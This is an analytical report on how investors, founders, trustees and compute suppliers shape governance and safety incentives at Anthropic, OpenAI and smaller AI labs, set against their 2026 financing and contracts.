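Investors' formal power was probably greatest soon after the Series C in 2023, when they gained their own board seat. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required either 61% of the directors or the director whom investors elected to approve a confidential list of decisions. Three directors out of five are only 60%, so even after the Trust gained its majority, its directors would have needed the support of either the investors' director or the one whom common stockholders elected.

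By September 2026, Anthropic had removed that rule from its charter, although loops thought a separate agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers. The listing then ended investors' separate right to elect a director. Investors lost formal power over the board during three years in which Anthropic raised more than $100 billion privately. This runs against Aghion and Bolton's model, but it fits the prediction that a company with far more offers than it needs can keep its restrictions, and it shows that such a company can even add to them.

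The trustees gained most of their power between 2023 and 2025, as fundraising brought forward their majority and then the higher thresholds for an override. The founders gained most of theirs in 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic was preparing shares with extra votes for its leaders, who had never had any, to protect them from pressure by outside stockholders. In September, Anthropic asked stockholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

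Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted. Without Class F, the founders would have entered the public market with perhaps a fifth of the votes. Activist investors could then have tried to win the three board seats that the Trust does not fill and used them to press for faster releases. Founder control prevents this as long as at least three founders remain and most of them agree.

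It also means that the stockholders gave more power to the people the Trust is supposed to watch. They may have trusted the founders' judgment or wanted a successful listing too much to refuse. Existing investors would soon be able to sell their shares at a large profit, so they may not have cared much about voting rights after that.

The founders will probably lose their advantage eventually. Once five of them have left, public stockholders will elect three directors and the trustees will still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. Who the trustees are, and whether they know enough about AI to choose directors who can judge its dangers, will then matter much more than it does today.

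## Terms attached to money from cloud and chip companies

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, as Lichtenberg reported on the day of the listing, but their shares carry no votes. The two companies can accept this more easily than a pension fund could, because they also rent computers to Anthropic and collect a fee when their own customers buy Claude.

### How an invested dollar comes back

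Suppose a cloud company pays $1 for non-voting shares in an AI company, which spends the dollar on renting the cloud company's computers. If running those computers costs 70 cents (an invented figure), the cloud company has acquired the shares for a net 70 cents, because the dollar came back as sales. If the lack of voting rights makes the shares worth only 80 cents, a pension fund that paid $1 for them would lose 20 cents, while the cloud company would still gain 10 cents.

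This works only if the investment brings in business the cloud company would not otherwise have had. When computing is scarce, the company could rent the same machines to someone else for a similar profit. A long contract is still valuable. In *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Global Data Center Hub explains that a tenant's promise to pay lets owners finance their data centers.

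Over time, the AI company pays the investor far more than the investor put in. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. That is about $6 for each dollar invested, and most of the money will have to come from Anthropic's customers.

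Money from Anthropic's customers can also reach the cloud companies in two ways. Sales through their marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic pays them a fee on those sales. It then spends much of the remaining revenue on computing. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculated that computing and infrastructure costs equaled about 58% of revenue in the third quarter.

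Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion in notes as payment for the rent, according to a contract that Rijo found among the listing exhibits. Anthropic cannot draw this credit as cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

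### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI

Microsoft never had a vote on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, though it held an observer's seat for several months in 2023 and 2024. Its influence came from contracts, which the two companies have rewritten several times:

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim on profit | Capped at a multiple of each investment | About 27% of the shares, no cap | No change |
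| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Reportedly about 20% | Reportedly about 20%, until a panel verifies AGI | Same rate until 2030, up to a total limit |
| Rights to OpenAI's models | Would end if OpenAI declared AGI | Until 2032, including AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Cloud services | Exclusive supplier, then first refusal from January 2025 | No first refusal; OpenAI to buy another $250 billion | OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud |

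The revenue share can be worth more to Microsoft than a capped claim on profit, because OpenAI owes it even while losing money. At OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion, a 20% share is $10 billion a year. Microsoft also sells computing to OpenAI, and its finance chief had expected since 2019 that these sales would be the larger source of income. So Microsoft had good reasons to invest despite a low profit cap, and it had an interest in OpenAI selling as much as possible.

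The AGI clause was meant to limit that interest. Transformer explains that under the earlier terms, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared it had built AGI. The nonprofit's board could therefore have kept the most powerful systems from OpenAI's main commercial partner. Since October 2025, an independent panel must verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its access to the models until 2032 either way. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first.

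The April 2026 amendment went further by making the revenue share independent of AGI, so declaring AGI now has little effect on what Microsoft receives. This weakened a structure that protected the mission, although it did not change any promise about testing or release. The old clause may have been hard to use, since the board would have had to invoke it against the company that supplied most of OpenAI's computing.

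Microsoft could obtain these changes because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure. According to Fortune, the restructuring took nearly a year to negotiate and reportedly caused tension between the companies. SoftBank's deadline put $10 billion to $20 billion of OpenAI's funding at risk. This situation resembles the hold-up problem in the theory of staged finance.

But Microsoft's power over the outcome had limits. It had a large stake to lose if the restructuring failed, and it gave up its right to be OpenAI's first choice of cloud supplier and any claim on OpenAI's consumer hardware. In return it got uncapped shares, longer access to the models, and a spending commitment about 19 times the $13 billion it had invested.

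### Amazon's and Nvidia's money for OpenAI

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. The other $35 billion depended on conditions that the companies did not specify when they announced the deal. Press reports had named a stock market listing or the achievement of AGI as possible conditions. If a listing was one of them, the deal gave OpenAI a strong reason to go public, and Amazon did not need a vote to influence that decision.

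OpenAI also agreed to buy much more computing from Amazon. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion in contracts between Amazon and the two AI companies. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves $138 billion for OpenAI, nearly three times Amazon's planned investment.

Nvidia had planned an even closer link between investment and purchases. In September 2025 it announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. The plan never became a binding contract. Nvidia instead put $30 billion into the round that OpenAI completed in March 2026, and OpenAI committed to using large amounts of computing capacity built on Nvidia's chips.

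### Amazon's and Google's terms with Anthropic

Anthropic's suppliers have also promised it more money, and the conditions are public because Anthropic had to file the contracts before listing. The main terms after the listing were as follows:

| Company | Shares held | Anthropic must pay | Further money available | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, plus notes | At least $110.0 billion by 2036 | Up to $15 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
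| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion by 2033 | Up to $10 billion | Revenue targets and terms in other compute contracts |
| Broadcom | Under 1% bought at listing | About $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Up to $42 billion in notes | Only for chip rent |
| Microsoft | Under 1% bought at listing | At least $47.2 billion by 2033 | None disclosed | None |

Google's condition is most likely to affect a safety decision, because Google could defer its money if Anthropic delayed a model and missed its revenue target. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic has so far exceeded these targets. The filed contract omits the figures, so outsiders can't tell how long a delay would make Anthropic miss one. Google offered $20 billion on these terms in March 2026, but half of that offer lapsed when Google bought shares at the listing.

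Amazon invests in Anthropic in installments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A delayed release wouldn't necessarily affect those milestones, although Anthropic might be reluctant to expand if it had less to sell.

The contracts also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. These caps do little to protect Anthropic, because each investor can waive its own. Amazon has chosen not to waive its cap, perhaps to avoid regulators' attention. Amazon holds 14.6% of the outstanding shares, so the 12% cap must be calculated on a larger number of shares.

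Because of the cap, Amazon could convert only some of its notes at the listing, but it has little reason to demand repayment of the rest. Its notes had a face value of $6.2 billion, while the shares it had yet to receive were worth about $128 billion at the listing price, based on the share count in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) by Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic did badly and Amazon preferred repayment, Amazon could recover some of the loan by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

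Amazon's and Google's shares can gain votes if they are sold. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon and Google sold their stakes, the founders would have a smaller share of the Class A vote. The founders would still outvote everyone else through their Class F share, but the change would matter if they deadlocked or most of them left.

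### The suppliers' purchase at the listing

Anthropic's closing announcement confirms the reports that its compute partners bought shares alongside the public offering. Amazon was not among the seven buyers.

Cape Fear Advisors puts Micron's and Microsoft's purchases at $1 billion each and the TSMC subsidiary's at $500 million. Of the largest buyers, Google and AMD were using money they had already promised, and Nvidia was probably fulfilling a promise from November 2025. If so, at least $22.5 billion of the $26.0 billion came from deals made before the listing.

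The purchase is weak evidence that these companies approved of Anthropic's governance in November 2026, because they had mostly made their decisions earlier, while negotiating to sell it chips or computing. They didn't get a lower price than the public, but unlike many early shareholders in a new listing, they didn't agree to wait before selling their shares.

### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

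Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes and when its author calculated it:

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Hoffman and colleagues, October 26 | Future leases for computing and infrastructure |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini, October 26 | The $417 billion plus Google-designed chips for 2028 to 2031 |
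| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, October 26 | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, October 28 | All compute commitments, rounded |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's filing of November 2 | All purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's filing of November 10 | The same, updated |

The October filing left the overall totals blank, so journalists had to add up the contracts themselves. Hoffman and colleagues reported only the leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added an estimate for Google's chips. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) included the minimum payments to cloud companies, and Mowshowitz presumably included them too in his rounder figure.

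Anthropic's own figure of $900.9 billion is the best of these, but its table of commitments omits the estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips. Including that amount would bring the total to slightly over $1 trillion.

Anthropic could avoid some of this spending. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of its contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Google and Amazon will charge Anthropic the difference if it spends less than the minimum. Anthropic can end its contracts with the three large cloud companies only if they seriously breach them, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

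The payments also stretch over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

### What competition authorities found

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The commission had used its legal powers to obtain the companies' private documents.

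The staff found that the cloud companies received large stakes in the AI companies and, in some cases, a share of their revenue. Some also had rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions, or to be an exclusive supplier. The AI companies agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that these terms could make it expensive for the AI companies to change suppliers and could give the investors access to sensitive technical and business information.

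This is good evidence that investors can gain influence without ordinary votes. But the staff were studying competition, and their report did not show that any investor had used its rights to change a safety practice.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined only whether it could review each partnership as a merger. It decided in September 2024 that it couldn't review Amazon's investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK business was too small to meet the legal thresholds. Two months later it found that Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers.

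In March 2025 the authority concluded that Microsoft, by contrast, had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not acquired actual control. An important part of the inquiry was Microsoft's supply of computing, which OpenAI had recently come to depend on less. The authority also considered Microsoft's possible role in Sam Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023.

These decisions are a less useful guide to 2026 because they came before Google's March 2026 financing agreement, most of Anthropic's minimum spending commitments, and Amazon's investment in OpenAI.

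### Whether bills matter more than votes

Critics of the AI companies' funding might worry more about the companies' payment obligations than about investors' voting rights. A director elected by Anthropic's Trust can ignore a non-voting investor's wishes but not a $70 billion bill. In its prospectus, which Kahn quotes, the company acknowledges that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

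For now, Anthropic could afford a substantial delay. If it held back a model for six months and lost a quarter of its revenue during that time, it would lose about $10 billion, based on October's annualized revenue of $81 billion. The company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sean, and the listing raised another $117.6 billion before fees. The loss would be about 4% of the two amounts combined.

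Anthropic's finances look tighter in later years. After next year's bills, about $381 billion remains due by the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue would have to grow by almost half just to cover its computing costs. A long delay in 2028 could be much harder to afford than the same delay today.

Dario Amodei has said that the company leaves a margin for this. In December 2025, EconoTimes reports, he said it buys computing on the assumption that growth will be near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. A company that can survive such slow growth should also survive some delays. But it may have already used up that margin if growth has been disappointing for other reasons.

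OpenAI has less financial room than Anthropic. AIStockWire puts OpenAI's computing contracts at $730.4 billion, nearly 15 years of its current annualized revenue, and Anthropic's at $900.9 billion, about 11 years of revenue. OpenAI was also struggling to finish a $20 billion funding round in December 2026. It may be able to renegotiate some of its computing contracts, since most have no published cancellation terms.

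The minimum payments also affect who wants a delayed release to go ahead. If Anthropic uses less computing because it has postponed a release, Google and Amazon still get their minimums. They lose some sales fees and perhaps some of the value of their Anthropic shares, but their computing income is partly protected. Anthropic bears most of the cost, so the pressure to release is more likely to come from its own managers than from its suppliers.

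Much of this pressure comes from computing bills rather than investor influence. Anthropic would face the same bills if its suppliers owned none of its shares. It signed the contracts to stay at the frontier, and the prospectus describes computing as essential to doing so. The clearest exception is Google's revenue condition, but the $10 billion at stake is small compared with Anthropic's cash.

AI companies usually respond to concerns about dependence by using several suppliers. Anthropic has built software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and according to Forlini, it plans to lease its own data centers through a program called Anthropic Direct. Microsoft, once OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, now accounts for about a third of OpenAI's contracts by value, slightly less than Oracle.

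Using several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to demand a change in policy by threatening to leave. It does not reduce the total bill, though, and several minimum payments can be harder to escape than one. Replacing a supplier at short notice is also expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long contracts, and Rijo reports that this was a main cause of its operating loss.

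Anthropic's long contracts with Google and Amazon give it some protection from such threats. Its agreements with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, offer much less. From early 2027 either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice, according to Zinner, and by then Anthropic expects to be spending about $3.1 billion a month on them, or about $37 billion a year. That is more than the average annual minimums it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and is not among its disclosed investors, so the supplier that could most easily disrupt Anthropic's work may own no shares in it.

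## Comparison with other AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have raised record sums under unusual limits on their investors, but two companies can't show whether the limits made much difference. Google and Meta add little, although both publish safety policies, because they pay for AI largely out of the profits of other businesses. The companies below all needed outside money:

| Company | Mission structure | Money raised | Main investors | Status in late 2026 |
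|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Benefit corporation until May 2024 | Over $40 billion, including debt | Venture firms, Fidelity, Gulf investors | Merged into SpaceX |
| Safe Superintelligence | None reported | At least $7 billion | Venture firms, Alphabet, Nvidia | No revenue |
| Thinking Machines | Public benefit corporation (PBC) | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | Venture firms, Nvidia | Seeking about $5 billion |
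| TypeSafe AI | None reported | $870 million in its Series A | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia | Selling to businesses |
| Discovery Loop | PBC | $1.2 billion | Radical Ventures | Newly founded |
| Goodfire | PBC | About $209 million | Venture firms, one safety fund | Worth $1.25 billion in February |
| Apollo Research | PBC with "mission seats" on its board | Undisclosed seed round | Venture firm, several safety funds | Selling its first products |
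| Conjecture | None reported | About $10 million by 2023 | Technology founders and investors | Founding chief executive has left |

None of these companies has a profit cap or a trust that elects most of its board. They can show how investors react to milder promises and how much money a lab can raise with no special structure.

### Why xAI dropped its benefit status

Elon Musk incorporated xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, which meant it had to aim for "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law also required an outsider to assess the company's impact each year, and xAI had to publish a report. Delaware law requires neither. xAI was planning to raise at least $1 billion at the time, so Musk presumably didn't expect the status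 to deter investors.

xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies with benefit status, as did Musk's own lawyer in a court filing against OpenAI. According to a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, xAI never published any of the required updates.

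No public evidence shows that an investor asked for the change. The timing suggests one may have, because xAI announced a $6 billion round in the same month, with Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Fidelity among the investors. Investors in a round that large read the charter, so they would have known about the change even if the public didn't. But a new round is also a convenient time to rewrite a charter for other reasons. Andreessen Horowitz was already one of the largest investors in PBCs, and Fidelity later helped lead a round at Anthropic, so neither seems to object to benefit status as such.

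xAI had a simpler motive of its own. It was failing to meet a legal duty to report, and dropping the status ended the duty. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that obtained the records, told reporters that xAI had used the label for branding and then discarded it without explanation, according to MEXC. The group is a critic of the company, but the missing reports support its view.

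The same article describes how xAI then started gas turbines at its Memphis data center without the pollution controls it had promised. Benefit status might not have prevented this, since xAI had already neglected the much easier task of writing a report. If the status had so little effect on the company's actions, investors had little reason to demand its removal.

### Safe Superintelligence and the promise to wait

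Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. The company said its only goal was to build an AI that can do everything people can without endangering them, and that it would not sell products in the meantime. A promise like this ought to deter conventional investors, because someone who wants a 15% annual return must expect twice the payout to accept a five-year delay.

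In September 2024, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel at a valuation of $5 billion, when it had ten employees. By April 2025 it had raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation from investors including Alphabet and Nvidia, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). The same article, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, attributes the valuation to the reputation of SSI's co-founder, Ilya Sutskever.

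In July 2026 Nvidia made another investment, in Sutskever's SSI. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) called SSI "a lab with no product". Before the investment, SSI gave Nvidia a rare look at its secret research. Press reports put the investment at $5 billion, and SSI expected its computing power to grow tenfold within a year.

The total SSI has raised is uncertain. 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reports that the data company PitchBook counted $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, but the two earlier rounds add up to only $3 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave the same $7 billion a month after the deal, so the figure may already include some of Nvidia's money.

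SSI is a good example of investor selection. Sutskever announced the terms in advance, and anyone who wanted quick revenue could invest elsewhere. But while OpenAI capped investors' returns, nothing in the public record limits what SSI's investors can earn if it succeeds. Investors will apparently accept a long wait for an unlimited payoff, but that is much weaker evidence about whether they would accept trustees who could refuse to release the finished product.

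SSI's promise to wait is also easy to change, since no reported contract or charter clause makes it binding. Globes wrote in August 2026 that SSI might be about to unveil a language model. If it does, Nvidia's latest investment, in July, probably won't be the reason, because a model nearly ready in August must have been under way before then. Earlier investors may have pressed for it, or Sutskever may have changed his mind.

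Nvidia's motives may also differ from those of the venture firms. SSI had mostly used Google's chips, and the deal gives it access to a large number of Nvidia's. Some of the money will probably return to Nvidia as sales, as with the cloud companies' investments in Anthropic, which makes it easier for Nvidia to wait for SSI to release a product.

### Reputation, revenue and structure

Thinking Machines, a public benefit corporation founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also began with a famous founder and no product. It raised $2 billion in its first round at a valuation above $10 billion, according to the Chinese newsflash *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* (DoNews). The company has since released models, starting with Inkling, which anyone can download (Wheatley, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*, July 2026).

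Thinking Machines Lab's next round has been harder to raise. DoNews reports that talks at a $50 billion valuation collapsed before the company settled on $40 billion in November. A third of the team has left, some of them for Meta, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. In September the venture firm Accel was in talks to lead the round, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Dina (2026) relayed in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that Nvidia would supply about half of the money.

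A founder's reputation seems to matter most in the first round, when investors have little else to judge. Murati's company is seeking a valuation more than three times its first, so her reputation still counts, but investors can now also consider the company's models and who has resigned.

Two other new labs allow a rough comparison of corporate structures. Discovery Loop, started by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, is also a PBC and raised $1.2 billion in its seed round, according to a Financial Times story summarized on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page. TypeSafe AI, whose announcement mentions no social mission, raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. That Discovery Loop raised more in an earlier round suggests that benefit status isn't a serious obstacle to fundraising, but Dean's fame may have offset such an obstacle, and two companies are too few to tell.

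TypeSafe AI claims in *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) that a third of the Fortune 500 use its model. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz joined its board in return for the funding. At Anthropic, by contrast, investors elected one of seven directors before the listing and none afterwards.

Revenue can't explain the first rounds at SSI, Thinking Machines or Discovery Loop. It matters much more once a company needs tens of billions of dollars, as OpenAI found in autumn 2026 when it had to correct its sales figures. Very few people have a reputation like Sutskever's, so most founders with a safety mission probably need evidence of sales much sooner.

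Sam Altman said in 2025 that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company". The other labs' fundraising is consistent with this, because an unusual corporate structure can make raising money somewhat harder without making it impossible. Their fundraising also suggests that a mild structure, such as public benefit corporation (PBC) status, has a small effect compared with a founder's reputation.

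### Small companies that sell safety

Smaller companies sell safety research or tools to the large labs and to businesses that use AI. Because safety is their product, their investors might object less to a safety mission. Three of these companies raised money in quite different ways.

**Apollo Research** tests whether AI models pursue hidden goals. It operated as a nonprofit until January 2026, when it became a PBC because it doubted that a nonprofit could meet the growing demand for its work. The investment firm 50Y led its seed round, and at least three investors that specialize in AI safety joined: Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF). Apollo Research (2026) wrote that the round was oversubscribed and that its investors "understand and support our mission".

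These investors accepted an unusual board. Its third and sixth seats are "mission seats", for directors who are independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo holds the third seat. Mission directors hold one of the board's three current seats and would hold two if it grew to six. The other directors can therefore outvote them, whereas Anthropic's trustees can elect a majority of its board.

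Apollo also handled its conversion differently from OpenAI. It had told donors since 2023 that it might become a company, and the company paid the nonprofit for its intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Philanthropists will still fund part of its governance and research, which makes that work less dependent on customer demand.

**Luthien**, another nonprofit that became a PBC, cited a funder's requirement as one of its reasons for converting. It had joined Seldon Lab, a start-up program that accepts only for-profit companies. It also cited slow grants and the need to ship products quickly. This is a small example of investor influence, though Luthien chose to apply to the program and could read its rules beforehand.

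**Goodfire** studies how neural networks work internally, a field called interpretability. A press release carried by Venture Capital Access Online confirms that it is also a PBC. It raised $7 million, $50 million and $150 million in three rounds between August 2024 and February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*. Juniper joined the last round, but the conventional firm B Capital led it, and most of the other named investors were general venture firms such as Lightspeed and Menlo.

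Work-Bench, an existing investor in Goodfire, gave a reason for investing that had little to do with the company's structure. In *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability*, the firm says it had known Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, for more than eight years and had backed his previous company. A founder's record helps even when the founder is far less prominent than Sutskever or Murati.

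Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the $150 million round, also said the company was putting more energy into using interpretability to train models. Some people in AI safety worry that training a model with these tools would make them less reliable for checking it afterwards. The post gives scientific and commercial reasons for the work and does not suggest that investors asked for a change of direction. Still, better models would be easier to sell to businesses than independent checks on another company's models.

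### A start-up that ran out of options

Søren Elverlin's start-up never got as far as negotiating over board seats. *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* (Elverlin, 2023) describes how he and three colleagues planned to automate office tasks with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Customers would give them data on where the model's reasoning failed, which they would use for safety research.

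The founder put about $55,000 of his own money into the company and took no salary. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that gives small grants, added $50,000 after he told it that the company had a 60% chance of failing. He kept the project as quiet as he could because he didn't want to help anyone build more powerful AI. This made it much harder to raise money and find customers. Investors can't easily judge a company that avoids attention, and his refusal to advance the technology ruled out some of the most profitable uses of his work.

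The start-up found one large customer, which paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project. The customer's automation department then began a competing project, and Microsoft was preparing to build similar features into Office. Tests with GPT-4 also suggested that the failures Elverlin wanted to study were just limitations of the older model. He closed the business after 18 months.

Elverlin doesn't describe a venture firm turning down a pitch, and he blames several problems that would have made even a company with no mission fail. The safety commitment mattered mainly because it led to secrecy, which left him with fewer possible backers when the other problems arose.

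*There should be more alignment driven startups* blames founders more than investors, arguing that people in the field raise "too little, too late" because they don't follow the usual advice on when and how much to raise. In an exchange included with the essay, one of its defenders conceded that safety companies might start "optimizing for what will appeal to investors" and neglect the work that would help most. Founders who follow the usual advice probably face more of that risk because they spend more time with investors.

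### Specialist investors and donors

A handful of venture funds exist for companies like these. SAIF, founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up program Y Combinator, initially invests $100,000 in each company. According to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, the money buys future shares at a company value of no more than $10 million, or a stake of about 1% before later rounds dilute it. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston also promises founders weekly meetings on finding customers and raising more money.

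*AI Safety & Entrepreneurship* lists others, including Juniper, Mythos Ventures and Lionheart Ventures. Halcyon Futures is a nonprofit and a venture fund. Its founder says on FounderLodge that in two years it helped start more than 20 organizations, which later raised over $300 million.

Donors have far more money than these funds, though most of it pays for research and policy work, not shares:

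| Funder | What it provides | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants | $5,000 to $200,000 each |
| SAIF | First investments | $100,000 each |
| Lionheart Ventures | Venture investments | $25 million in its first fund |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Grants, and some investments | About $100 million in grants planned for 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Grants | $400 million in 2025, about $1 billion expected in 2026 |

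Lionheart's figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Lionheart Ventures*. Most of the donors' figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which describes many of its numbers as best guesses. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, made an average grant of about $1.8 million in 2025. Jaan Tallinn finances another fund in the bulletin. He and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic.

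Growing companies soon need more money than the specialists can provide. Lionheart's entire first fund would have covered a sixth of Goodfire's $150 million round. A fund that size can't prudently put everything into one company, and a twentieth of it would cover less than 1% of the round. The donors in the bulletin together expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, less than Thinking Machines raised in its first round. A safety company therefore has to persuade conventional investors to fund it within a few years or stay small enough to live on grants.

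*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* predicts that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that there are too few organizations to use it. Some of this money now comes from the AI companies' own success. The bulletin forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. Researchers who accept that money will depend on the owner of a company they may need to criticize, which gives the foundation influence over them, though of a different kind from an investor's.

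Conventional investors prefer safety work that businesses already buy. Start-ups that combine AI and security raised $855 million in more than 150 seed rounds in the first seven months of 2026, according to Crunchbase figures in ChinaTechNews.com's *Venture Capital & Startup Funding Roundup, July 28, 2026*. The average round was therefore at most $5.7 million, or 57 times SAIF's first check. AIUC, a SAIF company that develops insurance standards for AI agents, raised $40 million in September, according to The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026).

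In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argues that safety must become profitable to grow, but says that "purely profit-driven solutions" are unlikely to work for some of the worst dangers, including existential threats from misaligned AI. He wants public money for work on those dangers. If he is right, investor selection also shapes which safety problems get attention, because founders who work on the unprofitable ones will rarely appear in venture records.

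In this small market, established companies get most of the money. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counted nine deals in part of 2026, and companies raising money for the first time received 9.3% of the total funding. With so few deals, one round the size of Goodfire's could account for most of the gap between first-time and established companies.

### The companies investors refused

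All of these comparisons suffer from *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded. Funding databases record completed rounds, but investors seldom announce refusals, and founders who hope to raise money again have good reason to keep quiet about them.

Suppose 40 founders ask investors to accept outside trustees like Anthropic's, and investors refuse 36 of them. Of those 36 companies, 20 close and 16 drop the trustees and get funded. A database would then list four companies with trustees, all funded. Someone reading it might conclude that trustees don't deter investors, when they deterred investors from backing nine in ten of the companies.

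Founders who fail to raise money often go unnoticed, which probably makes investors look more tolerant of limits than they are. This bias is worst for strict limits, because a founder who expects a refusal may never propose them. It also makes SSI a poor guide to what investors will accept. If a hundred unknown researchers had promised in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything, and had raised nothing, few people would have heard of them.

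Company registers partly solve the problem. Chen and Mezzanotti's study of Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs) could count companies that never raised money, because the state lists every PBC. But a register doesn't record founders who gave up on PBC status before incorporating, or what investors said in meetings.

Accounts by founders who failed have their own bias, since it is more comfortable to blame investors' dislike of a mission than a weak product. Elverlin's account is useful partly because he lists so many of his own mistakes. The best evidence would be the notes that venture firms and start-up programs keep on the companies they reject, especially when the same founders returned with looser terms.

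## Records of conduct: whether safety commitments weakened as money came in

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all loosened promises about when they would hold back a dangerous AI model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside investors. Google and Meta can draw on profits from other businesses, and their founders can outvote all other stockholders, so investors have little chance to demand weaker safeguards in return for funding. If investors were the main cause of weaker promises, Google and Meta should have kept theirs better than OpenAI and Anthropic did.

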